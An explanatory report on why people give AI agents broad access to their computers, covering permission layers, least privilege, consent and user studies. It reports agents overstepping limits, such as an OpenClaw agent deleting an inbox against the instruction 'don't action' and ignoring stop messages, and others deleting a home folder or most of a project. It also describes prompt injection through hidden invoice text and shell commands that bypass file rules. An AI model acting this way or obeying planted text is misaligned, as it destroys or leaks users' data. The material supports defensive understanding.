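# Why users grant AI agents broad permissions on their computers, and how vendor marketing shapes that choice

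## What a person hands over when an agent is given access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending email, to reach a goal that a person has set. If someone asks for help tidying a folder, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent can move the files itself. Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are agents that work on personal computers. They need permissions, which are settings or answers to prompts that let an agent reach a resource or take an action. Many users grant broad permissions, which allow far more than the current task needs or have no end date. To judge whether that trade-off is sensible, or how far vendors' marketing steers people into it, readers need to know what a permission lets an agent do, and the screen with the Allow button often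 leaves that vague.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, acts on that text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as a file reader or a web browser, and the model asks to use one by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. This loop may repeat hundreds of times in a single session. The most important tool is the shell, a text interface that can start practically any program on the machine. Commands that an agent runs there carry the user's own privileges, so the agent can do most of what the user could do at the keyboard.

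*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) also treats the agent as the language model and ordinary software together. The distinction between the two matters because any firm limit on the model's odd choices has to come from the software around it.

### Four layers of access

A user grants access at four layers: the operating system, online accounts, the web browser and the agent's own approval mode.

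macOS controls each app's access to certain locations separately. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders among them, along with removable storage. An app can have access to one of these and not the others. Full Disk Access is much broader. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* defines it as access to all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, Time Machine backups, and some administrative settings for every user of the machine. Apple created the permission for backup programs, which need that much access. Pogorelec's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) reports Apple's warning that some developers now use it in ways that could expose files, email, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the implications. The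 Eclectic Light Company notes that when an app has trouble reaching a folder, the simplest fix is usually to add it to the Full Disk Access list, which helps explain why the permission has spread beyond backup software.

Besides access to files, macOS can grant permissions that let one app operate another by clicking its buttons or sending it commands. Screen readers and voice-control tools depend on these permissions. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes Apple's description of a single switch in macOS 27.2 that lets an app view and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Apple is splitting that switch in version 27.3 so that a user can give an agent access to Mail but not Messages. In tests of the previous major version of macOS, The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) found that consent for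 some protected folders appeared to last indefinitely, because the user had no control for withdrawing it.

On Windows, the main boundary is the user account. A desktop program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it, so it can usually open all of that person's documents. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Alpert (2025) complains that although separate user accounts act as a security boundary on desktop systems in general, in practice people do all their work in one. Alpert adds that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and the files that hold login keys.

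Online accounts have their own limits, called account scopes. Each scope is something a user can allow another program to do, such as read a calendar or send mail. When someone connects an agent to a mailbox, the mail provider shows a page listing the scopes the agent is requesting. If the user accepts, the provider gives the agent a digital key that works only for those scopes. The provider enforces this limit on its own servers, so the agent can't exceed it, even by mistake. But scopes are coarse, and a single one for managing mail may cover both filing a message and moving it to the trash.

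When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser and accepts it as proof of identity on later visits. An agent that controls the logged-in browser therefore needs no password or list of permitted actions. Shopping, banking and payroll sites treat its clicks as the user's, unless a site asks for a new login. Browsers do keep each site's cookies away from other sites, and Alpert thinks a browser maker could build on this to let people choose which sites an agent may enter. Some products don't use the user's own browser. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote one when Michael and Roesner tried it in May and June 2026, but they found no way to set any permissions for it.

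The last part of the grant is the approval mode, which determines when the agent must ask the user before acting. An agent may ask every time, or it may pass each action to a second model, which approves it or objects. It may also follow standing rules, with the user marking types of action as "allow", "ask" or "never". Or it may never ask, a setting that Claude Code labels "dangerously skip permissions" and Codex users know as "yolo". Defaults differ considerably between products. Among the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, the default rules for using built-in file tools outside the project folder ranged from refusal in Gemini CLI to free access in Cursor.

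The agent's own software enforces the approval mode, whereas macOS, the mail provider and the browser enforce the other layers from outside the agent. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* gives an example. To operate a Mac, Codex needs permission for screen recording and accessibility, which in principle lets it do anything on the computer. Codex then asks the user, in its own window, which apps it may use. This list is useful, but only OpenAI's software enforces it, since macOS has already granted access to the rest. Such internal rules can have gaps. In 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues gathered, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent barred from opening a file could print its contents with a shell command. Some agents add a sandbox, in which the operating system confines commands to certain files,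 but most of these agents either leave it off until the user turns it on or offer to rerun a blocked command outside it.

### One small job through all four layers

If a user asks an agent to sort the invoices in a folder and email the accountant, the agent needs permission to read and move files in that folder, the accountant's address, and a way to send one message with attachments. It doesn't need to delete files, read old mail or visit websites. Under the security engineering principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires. People commonly grant broader access than that.

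| Layer | What the invoice job needs | A common grant | What else the grant opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system: files | Read and move files in one folder | Full Disk Access | All other documents, stored mail and messages, browsing history, backups |
| Operating system: other apps | Nothing, if the agent can send through the mail account | Control of other apps | Any program on the machine, including Mail and whatever accounts it holds |
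| Online account | Send one message | Read, send and manage mail | Years of correspondence, password-reset messages from other services, deletion |
| Browser | Nothing | Use of the logged-in browser | Every site where the user is signed in |
| Approval mode | One question before the message goes | Never ask | No pause before any of the above |

The layers in the table are less independent than they look. A careful user might give the agent a scope that can send mail but not read it, then turn on Full Disk Access because the agent could not find a folder. If the Mail app keeps copies of messages on the disk, the agent can now read them. An agent that can control other apps can also read and send messages through Mail without any scope at all. Programmers in particular tend to have login keys for online services in ordinary files, and an agent that can read such a file can use the key. In practice,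 the widest grant determines how much the agent can reach, so narrowing the others may achieve little.

The user can give the agent less access by copying the invoices into a new folder, opening only that folder to the agent, having it draft the message, and pressing Send themselves. This takes a little work every time.

### What the agent can do, what the user asked, what the user would accept

Like most requests, the invoice request is vague. It leaves open whether to organize the invoices by date or by supplier, and whether to send the accountant the files or just a note that they are ready. The agent has to fill these gaps, and three things that people easily confuse then begin to differ: what the permissions technically allow the agent to do, what the user asked for, which the request only loosely defines, and what the user would approve if someone described the action beforehand.

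Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices, and the March invoice is missing. If the agent has permission to read the user's mail, it can search the mailbox, find the invoice and add it to the folder. This is overreach, meaning an action the agent takes or proposes that the user's task did not call for, though many users would be delighted by it. Now suppose the agent sorts the invoices into folders by year, and the user's bookkeeping software can no longer find them. This is not overreach, because the user asked for sorting, but they would have refused if someone had told them about the effect on the software.

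Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separates what the user prefers from what the task authorizes. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions lay outside the assigned task, and participants approved many of them. Nobody can tell from an approval alone whether the person welcomed the extra action or failed to notice that it was extra, and in either case the approval does not make the action part of the original request.

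### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", described in posts reproduced on the programmer Willison's weblog (2026) how an agent had ignored her instructions. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sending it messages from her phone. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting. Her screenshot shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but the commands kept running. She ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" because she could not halt the agent from her phone.

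Yue's explanation is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a session with a shorter summary once the session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once. Landymore recounts in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks, and that its good record there had made her overconfident. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction. The agent's later output conflicted with this account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did, that it had violated the rule, and that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Yue's version is more believable, because her question had just put the rule back in the model's context, and a model's statement about its own earlier workings is generated text, produced without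 special access to what happened.

For permissions, it hardly matters whether the instruction disappeared or went unheeded, because either way no software checked the agent's commands against it. The agent's mailbox access allowed deletion, and "don't action" was only a written instruction. Yan cites the incident to show that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. An enforced boundary would have been a scope that excluded deletion, or a harness that held back every delete command until Yue pressed a button. OpenClaw may have had an enforced stop command. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that the program hard-codes a response to "stop" on its own. Her messages included other words, which could be why they did nothing.

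The case was famous because of Yue's job, but similar failures appear in other reports. Zhong and colleagues attribute 56 of their 290 reports at least partly to a model that did not follow explicit instructions. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and compaction removed it from the model's context in 28, with some overlap. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still could not follow one that compaction had removed.

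### Mistakes and planted text

No attacker was involved in Yue's loss. Harm can come from an agent's own mistakes as well as from attackers, and mistakes were the more common cause in the Zhong collection, where the model took a wrong action in 130 reports. In one, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. In the shell, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, and the agent did not mark the character as part of a name, so the command deleted the home folder instead. This one-character mistake did so much damage because the agent had permission to delete everything the user owned.

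The collection covers 13 agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of its reports come from the code-hosting site GitHub. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to do damage, but they are better evidence of what the damage looks like. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among those where recoverability was known, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover.

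The other route is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text hidden in a page, file or message as an instruction. For example, one supplier's invoice might contain a line of white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to send the contents of the folder to a certain address. The agent has to read the invoice to sort it, and both the user's request and the hidden line reach the model as text. Michael and Roesner describe agents as unavoidably conflating instructions and data. Prompt injection accounts for only 21 of the 290 reports, but that is probably an undercount, because users notice a deleted home folder at once but may never notice that a password file was copied. The reports of harm that the affected user never discovered came from security researchers.

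Alpert uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, exposure to text that outsiders wrote, and a way to send information out. The invoice job has all three even in its narrowest form, so least privilege does not make it safe, but it does limit what the hidden line of white text can reach. With one folder and a scope that can only send, the supplier's trick can steal at most a set of invoices. If the user has turned on Full Disk Access, given the agent the logged-in browser and told it never to ask for approval, the same line can reach the mail archive, private messages and the bank account.

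## Why broad access can look like the better bargain

Many people who know these risks still choose the widest setting. Some are careless, but there is also a reasonable argument for broad access, and it is worth considering before blaming the choice on laziness or marketing.

The argument for broad access competes with the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have as much access as its task requires and no more. A backup program with Full Disk Access complies because it has to copy everything, but an invoice sorter with the same permission does not. A grant can also be too broad in what it allows or how long it lasts. An agent looking for duplicate photos across a whole disk has to read the whole disk, but the search doesn't require permission to delete photos or access that continues into the following week.

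The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A developer can usually list in advance the files a conventional program will open, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. A workable test is whether the agent could finish the user's task without the access. An agent asked to sort a folder of invoices can still sort it and report that the March invoice is missing, so it doesn't need access to the mailbox, even if that access would be useful.

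The argument for granting broad access at the start is that an agent is more useful the more it can reach, nobody knows in advance what a task will need, and granting access piece by piece takes time. All three premises are at least partly true. Whether they justify opening everything depends on the alternatives, which include opening one folder at a time, giving the agent an isolated workspace, and using a file system that can undo the agent's changes.

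### Reach and usefulness

An agent with no access to anything can only chat. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw needs account credentials, local files and third-party plugins to act for its user, and attributes its rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup.

Users' own accounts support this. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts and comments about using OpenClaw by what mattered to the writer and whether the writer got it. Satisfaction was highest in posts about the agent acting on its own, 77.3% of which described the writer getting what mattered to them. These users kept giving the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. They mostly reported saving time, not getting better work. The counts cover posts,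 not people, and the finding about widening access comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts, so it shows that the pattern exists among enthusiasts but not how common it is.

The same researchers also found agents doing useful work within tight limits. One user ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another, who had helped other people fix their setups, observed that the setups that last belong to people who can explain in a sentence what their agent does.

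The premise also conflates two things users want, broad access and freedom from interruption. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer Willison (2025) says Claude Code feels like a completely different product with its permission checks off. He had breakfast while it got a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware, which took 40 minutes and three further prompts. But he had started it in a fresh container, an isolated environment that normally has no access to the user's own documents, so the agent could act without asking but had access to very little. Limiting access this way sacrifices almost nothing in programming experiments, but it doesn't help with an inbox, because the agent has to work on the private data itself.

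### Unpredictable needs

There is good evidence that it's hard to predict what an agent will need to access. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 misuse reports, found that agents often have legitimate reasons to work outside the project folder. Programs read settings from the user's home folder, package managers write to shared locations, and people spread one job over several directories. Zhong and colleagues conclude that fixed rules set in advance don't suit agents well, and they list overly rigid policies as a cause in 130 of the reports. Isolated workspaces, or sandboxes, also caused problems. In 41 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as a test suite, or left too much exposed inside it.

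But a rule that is too loose also fails. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection was still off after that chore was done, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Users who can't predict what an agent will need have reason to want access that can grow during the work. They can allow for this by opening everything at the start or by adding folders as the agent needs them. Granting too little access only interrupts the work, whereas granting too much may cause an irreversible loss.

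### The time it takes to be careful

The most persuasive argument for broad access is that interruptions add up. One Reddit user asked how to stop a Mac mini from requesting permission for things they had already told the agent to do. Users described the value at stake as met in only 29.4% of the 1,914 posts that Ma and colleagues classified as about the work of supervising an agent.

Ma and colleagues distinguish gates from requests. A gate is a boundary the user sets once, such as a rule that nothing goes out until a person presses Send. A request is a question the user has to answer while the agent is working. The complaints were mostly about requests. Limiting an agent to one folder is a gate, and if the folder contains everything the job needs, the limit takes no more of the user's time after the first minute. Narrow access takes a lot of time mainly when the software enforces it through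 repeated requests.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to keep the limits but drop most of the questions. It is a layer on top of the Linux file system, the part of the operating system that handles every read and write. The agent sees what looks like the ordinary disk, but its changes go into a holding area and don't reach the real files until the user accepts them at the end. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

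None of this helps with reading, because once an agent has seen a password, that can't be undone. So when a command tries to read a file in a sensitive place, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that file. Suppose an agent builds a program containing a malicious component that tries to copy the user's login key. A normal approval prompt would show a routine build command, but YoloFS shows the path of the key, so the user can refuse that one access and make the refusal permanent. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the rules build up as it becomes clear what access the work needs.

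The evaluation of YoloFS included 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own let the damage through in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, but they were still in the holding area, where a user could reject them. The evaluation also measured the burden on the user with another 112 tasks, each a single ordinary file operation.

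| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The supposed trade-off between safety and time therefore depends partly on how vendors build the software. Codex gets the same low figure by letting the agent write freely inside a sandbox and asking only when a command has to run outside it. However, the projects in the damage tests had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a script answered yes to every prompt in the routine tasks, so the results count questions but don't show how well a person would answer them. In the three cases that Claude missed, a tired user would have to catch the problem by reading the final list of changes carefully. YoloFS also covers only files on Linux, so it can't recall an email or undo a bank transfer,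 and Mac users can't run it.

### The cost that the argument leaves out

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the time saved and usefulness gained outweigh the extra risk. The right comparison is with the best narrower setup, since almost nobody is choosing between full access and none.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that broad access saves five minutes per working day compared with granting access folder by folder, or about 21 hours a year. If recovering from the loss of a mail archive and all documents would take 400 hours, broad access saves time overall only if it raises the yearly chance of that loss by less than about 5 percentage points. Someone with complete backups, who could recover in ten hours, would save time even if the loss happened every year. Backups greatly reduce the harm from deletion, but they don't protect against leaks.

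Nobody knows the real probability of misuse, and the misuse reports don't establish it. Users also tend to overlook what other people could lose. A mailbox contains messages from friends, clients and doctors, who don't get the five minutes the user saves.

### Where professionals say they draw the line

People who use agents for a living would presumably prefer broad access if it were plainly the better bargain. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026. Half worked in Sweden, and 14 used AI assistants daily. The researchers then used the interview findings to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. The permission questions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or were not sure whether they had.

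| Answer | Request or circumstance | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards on risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | An action that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
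| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

"More likely" here means more likely than for other requests, so the 98.1% in the first row would not necessarily approve every read-only request. Still, these preferences look a lot like least privilege. Most of the practitioners favour limited scope and isolated environments, and most rule out the mailbox access that makes a personal assistant useful. More than half (56.1%) want finer controls than they have now. One gave saving time as a reason for narrower access instead of broader access, writing that they wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools so that they would not have to monitor them all the time.

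Respondents' enthusiasm for read-only access is a bit worrying. Such access can expose secrets, even though it feels harmless because it changes nothing. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks in the Zhong collection. Read-only access to a programmer's home folder usually includes login keys, which most of them would presumably put under "never".

When a permission request appears, 47.7% of respondents say they read it carefully and 33.6% say they skim it. Some look only at particular parts, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% the command or title. Another 20.6% approve by default, while 22.4% refuse blanket permission and want an agent to ask each time. Most respondents (76.6%) say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee said it is tempting to stop checking because the agent is supposed to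 save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding of their agents, whereas 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial and 0.9% none. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing these results directly, since the survey offered fixed options and the interviews were open conversations. They add that people generally overrate their own understanding. The interviews seem the better guide, because half an hour of questions gives people time to discover what they can't explain. One interviewee said they understood only the output and other "observable things". Among survey respondents, 62.6% had questioned whether an agent was really doing what it claimed.

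All of this is self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues had no logs of what participants clicked. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which probably attracted people with strong views on permissions. They also studied only professionals. A person who has never heard of administrator rights can't have a firm rule against granting them, so the figures are a poor guide to what the general public would refuse.

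### Why people go past their own limits

Users may not keep to the limits they state in a questionnaire once they are working. One interviewee, asked about working under pressure, described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and found that it had changed other projects too.

Present bias is one possible explanation. People tend to give immediate benefits more weight relative to later harms than they would if they were planning ahead. Permission screens seem well suited to trigger this bias, since the task moves forward as soon as the user agrees, while any harm is uncertain and probably weeks away. Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. On a five-point scale, their average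 agreement that it had advantages over the alternatives was 3.85, compared with 3.18 for statements about its risks and 3.21 for privacy concerns. Although they saw some risk, their intention to keep using it averaged 3.90.

That fits present bias, but it fits a sensible trade just as well, in which someone knowingly accepts a small risk for a large benefit. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to find people who choose narrow access for next Monday but switch to broad access when Monday comes. Du's survey couldn't show such a switch because it questioned people only once. It also left out anyone whose worries had kept them from trying OpenClaw.

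Regret would be another sign, and *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found some among 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest for emailing a professor, at 3.10 out of 5, and the wish for the agent to ask first was highest for that task, at 4.65. Students were unhappy when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success. But the researchers had set up the agent's access, so the students were not regretting a permission they had chosen. The experiment is better evidence that people want different limits for different tasks, which a single broad grant can't provide.

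Experience can mislead even unbiased users. If an agent did serious damage once in a thousand runs, a user would have about a 90% chance of seeing none in the first hundred. Over fifteen hundred runs, the chance of serious damage at least once would be about 78%. Summer Yue had trusted her agent after it worked for weeks on a test inbox without serious damage. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called this a "rookie mistake".

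Resignation is a different mechanism, in which people want more privacy but believe it is already lost, so refusing one more request seems pointless. There is little direct evidence of this among agent users. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites research on "privacy fatigue", in which repeated authorization requests make people less willing to inspect the details, but that is closer to tiredness than to resignation. The practitioners who asked Salerno and colleagues for finer controls don't sound resigned either.

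When users do grant broad access out of resignation, they probably wrongly equate an agent with the large companies that already know a great deal about them, so one more may not seem to matter. Unlike a mail provider that stores someone's messages, an agent can delete them because it misunderstood an instruction, or forward them because a stranger's email contained hidden text. Giving an agent access to a mailbox therefore adds new risks, even for someone who has given up on keeping secrets from technology firms.

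The influence of other users is easier to see. Psychologists call it social proof. People who are unsure what to do take other people's behaviour as evidence of what is sensible. OpenClaw's spread in China in early 2026, where users called running it "raising a lobster", is an example. City News Service reported a "fear of missing out" frenzy and a queue of more than 1,000 people outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for free installation. Videos of people running their agents flooded social media, according to Sinica Podcast's *Our phrase of the week is*. A user quoted in Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) worried about both the cost of running a lobster and being left out without one.

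Some people were enthusiastic about OpenClaw for ordinary reasons. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker, told Reuters that it helps with practical things, and he hoped it would organize his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot could (*OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers*, 2026). A later backlash from so-called "lobster victims" prompted regulators to act, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment*.

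These reports describe people installing an agent but don't include how much access they then gave it. It is fairly safe to infer that they gave it considerable access, because the program can do little without it. The vendors' role is clearer. Tencent offered the free installation that drew the queue, and cloud companies earn money when people run agents on their servers. The promotion helped produce a crowd that could look like a thousand people independently judging the agent worth installing.

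Among programmers, the example often comes from a respected colleague. Willison wrote that he had not been brave enough to turn off Claude Code's permission checks until he watched a talk by Armin Ronacher, another well-known developer, who credited the setting with a huge gain in productivity. Willison decided to copy him, but only inside a container. Someone who followed the same recommendation without a container would be taking a much larger risk.

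### Steve Yegge's wager

These explanations are hardest to apply to experts who describe the danger accurately and grant broad permissions anyway. Steve Yegge has been programming for 40 years and builds software for running many coding agents at once. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced in July, Yegge says he likes to give his agents more and more permissions to see how far he can push their productivity. He had not yet given them access to his bank account. He had given one agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He writes that running agents with the checks off is "dangerous and stupid", and that only people willing to take dangerous and stupid risks should do it.

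His position is consistent, because he states a condition for taking the risk and says, in effect, that he meets it. He told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that early AI tools were like an unfinished hover bike in a video game. Everyone complains that it keeps crashing, but he accepts the crashes because it's "faster than walking".

The wager also makes more sense for Yegge than it would for most people. He can diagnose and repair a locked network, and he learns something from each failure that he can use in his own tools and writing. He keeps his agents' task records in a system that preserves their full history, and the successor to his agent software, introduced in *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (Yegge, 2026), uses versioned databases, which keep earlier states of the data. In the earlier calculation, then, his gain is unusually large and much of his loss is recoverable. He held back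 access to his bank account, where a loss might not have been recoverable.

Willison is just as keen on letting agents run unattended, but he wants them in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. In his talk, he argued both that people should always turn the permission checks off and that they never should, and he used the sandbox to reconcile the two. Most of his code is public, so a leak would do him little harm. He has since said that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he trusted, but only for kinds of problems he had already seen it handle. Better models reduce the risk from plain mistakes, but they protect less against prompt injection, where Willison's rule is to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model controls what it does next.

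Leading programmers do run their agents with the checks off, but a beginner who hears this is likely to have one computer, one user account and no recent backup, with family photos and tax records on the same disk. The same setting would expose the beginner to losses that Yegge has mostly arranged to survive and that Willison keeps out of the agent's reach.

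## When clicking Allow counts as consent

Yegge turned off his agents' permission checks knowing roughly what could go wrong, so he seems to have consented to the risk. What a beginner agrees to by choosing the same setting is much less clear. This matters because consent changes what others may rightly do. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". An agent that goes through someone's mail is either providing a service or intruding, depending on whether they consented, even though the button they clicked is the same in both cases.

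The most developed account of consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing, under a particular description. For a competent adult, four conditions recur in this literature and in the writing on privacy that borrows from it:

- The consent is informed. The person understands the main facts, including the serious risks. One legal test asks which details a reasonable person would find pertinent.
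- It is specific. Agreeing to an agent reading one folder of invoices is not agreeing to it reading the disk.
- It is voluntary. Nobody obtained it by threats, and the person could have refused.
- It is revocable. The person can change their mind, and the access then stops.

How strictly these conditions apply depends on the stakes. The encyclopedia's rough rule is that consent must be more robust when the intervention is riskier, touches something more private, or comes from an unsupervised practitioner with conflicting interests. By that rule, letting an agent check the weather requires almost no formality, but letting it delete mail unattended, when its vendor profits from heavy use, requires much more robust consent.

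Philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, or only to have had a fair chance to understand it. Some hold that if a doctor explains a treatment clearly and the patient doesn't listen, the patient's consent is still valid, because the doctor has done everything that fairness requires. A software vendor could make the same defence, but it works only if an ordinary user could have followed the explanation.

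Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguished two senses of informed consent. In the first, autonomous authorization, a person who understands a proposal and is not controlled by others actively permits it. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* takes autonomous authorization to be the basic meaning. However, a person can be legally committed without having authorized anything in that sense. *Anumati* (2026) notes that under a US model law on electronic transactions, a contract that an electronic agent forms binds the person the agent acts for, even if that person knows nothing about it.

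### Notice, acquiescence and assigning a task

Notice is one of three other things that look like consent in a software company's records. A vendor gives notice by, for example, publishing a page explaining that Full Disk Access includes stored mail. A user can agree without seeing the page, or see it and not agree. Solove objects to a common approach in US privacy law that treats people as consenting if a company posted a notice and they didn't opt out. In his view, failing to opt out shows only inertia and inattention.

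Acquiescence, or going along with something, sometimes counts as consent by convention, as when a patient sees the needle and silently holds out an arm. No such convention exists for a user who notices the agent opening a mailbox and lets it continue. The user may approve, or may assume that the program is working as it should.

Assigning a task comes closest to consent, because asking for a result usually implies permission for the obvious steps toward it, though not for every step that might help. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their study of practitioners that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

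### The argument from the click

People who defend a broad grant often say that the user clicked Allow and therefore consented to what the agent did. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The user clicked Allow.
2. The click expressed a decision to permit something.
3. The user understood what the permission covered and what could go wrong.
4. The user was free to refuse.
5. What the agent later did falls within what the user permitted.
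6. The user had the right to permit it.

A log can prove the click, though not always who was at the keyboard. Everything else needs separate evidence.

Freedom to refuse is usually the easiest condition of consent to establish. A home user who turns down an agent's request loses some convenience, but nobody has threatened them. Solove would be more sceptical, because he thinks manipulation, which lies between persuasion and coercion, is so common online that any finding of free agreement deserves less confidence. A user may also be free to refuse an agent altogether but not to refuse part of what it asks for. If the only choices are to share the whole mailbox or get no help with invoices, clicking Allow shows only that the user preferred the bundle to nothing. They may not have wanted the agent to have their old mail.

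### What Android users noticed and understood

The best early test of whether users notice and understand permission requests comes from phones. In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions before it installed an app, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 users online, then watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. Those 25 didn't know the researchers worked on security.

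In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share in the laboratory was almost the same, at 4 of 24 people. Another ten didn't look but knew the list existed, and the remaining ten didn't know that the page they had just passed through contained one. "I don't ever pay attention," one said. "I just accept and download it."

Felt and colleagues asked each survey respondent what three randomly chosen permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Laboratory participants also did badly when explaining the permissions of an app they already used, describing 39% of them correctly on average.

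Participants also had to say whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One who answered incorrectly had done some Android programming. He didn't know whether texting had its own permission, so he assumed that others on the list included it. Users can't tell what a permission leaves out unless they know which other permissions exist. The same problem probably arises with Full Disk Access, whose name refers to a disk but not to the private messages stored on it.

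Felt and colleagues conclude that users can't give informed consent if they don't realize the risks, and they recommend warnings that describe possible harm instead of naming a technical resource. However, five of the 25 users paid attention to permissions at least sometimes and understood them reasonably well. Phones now mostly ask for permission when an app needs it, so the percentages don't apply to today's agents. But they are a reason to distrust self-assessment, including that of the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they fully understood their agents.

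### Sharing data that the task did not need

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent for AI agents. They recruited 205 adults in the United States through the research platform Prolific and excluded two for invalid responses. To make participants more careful, the researchers first asked about their attitudes to privacy. Participants then pretended to train a futuristic personal assistant on a purpose-built website, using vignettes (short imagined situations).

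In five questions, participants picked the tools and data that the assistant would need for a request. In another 20, the assistant asked to use specific data, and participants could always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. Five of these 20 questions also asked for data that the task did not need. Every permission question warned that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. The requests covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance, and the researchers checked answers against their own list of what each tool required.

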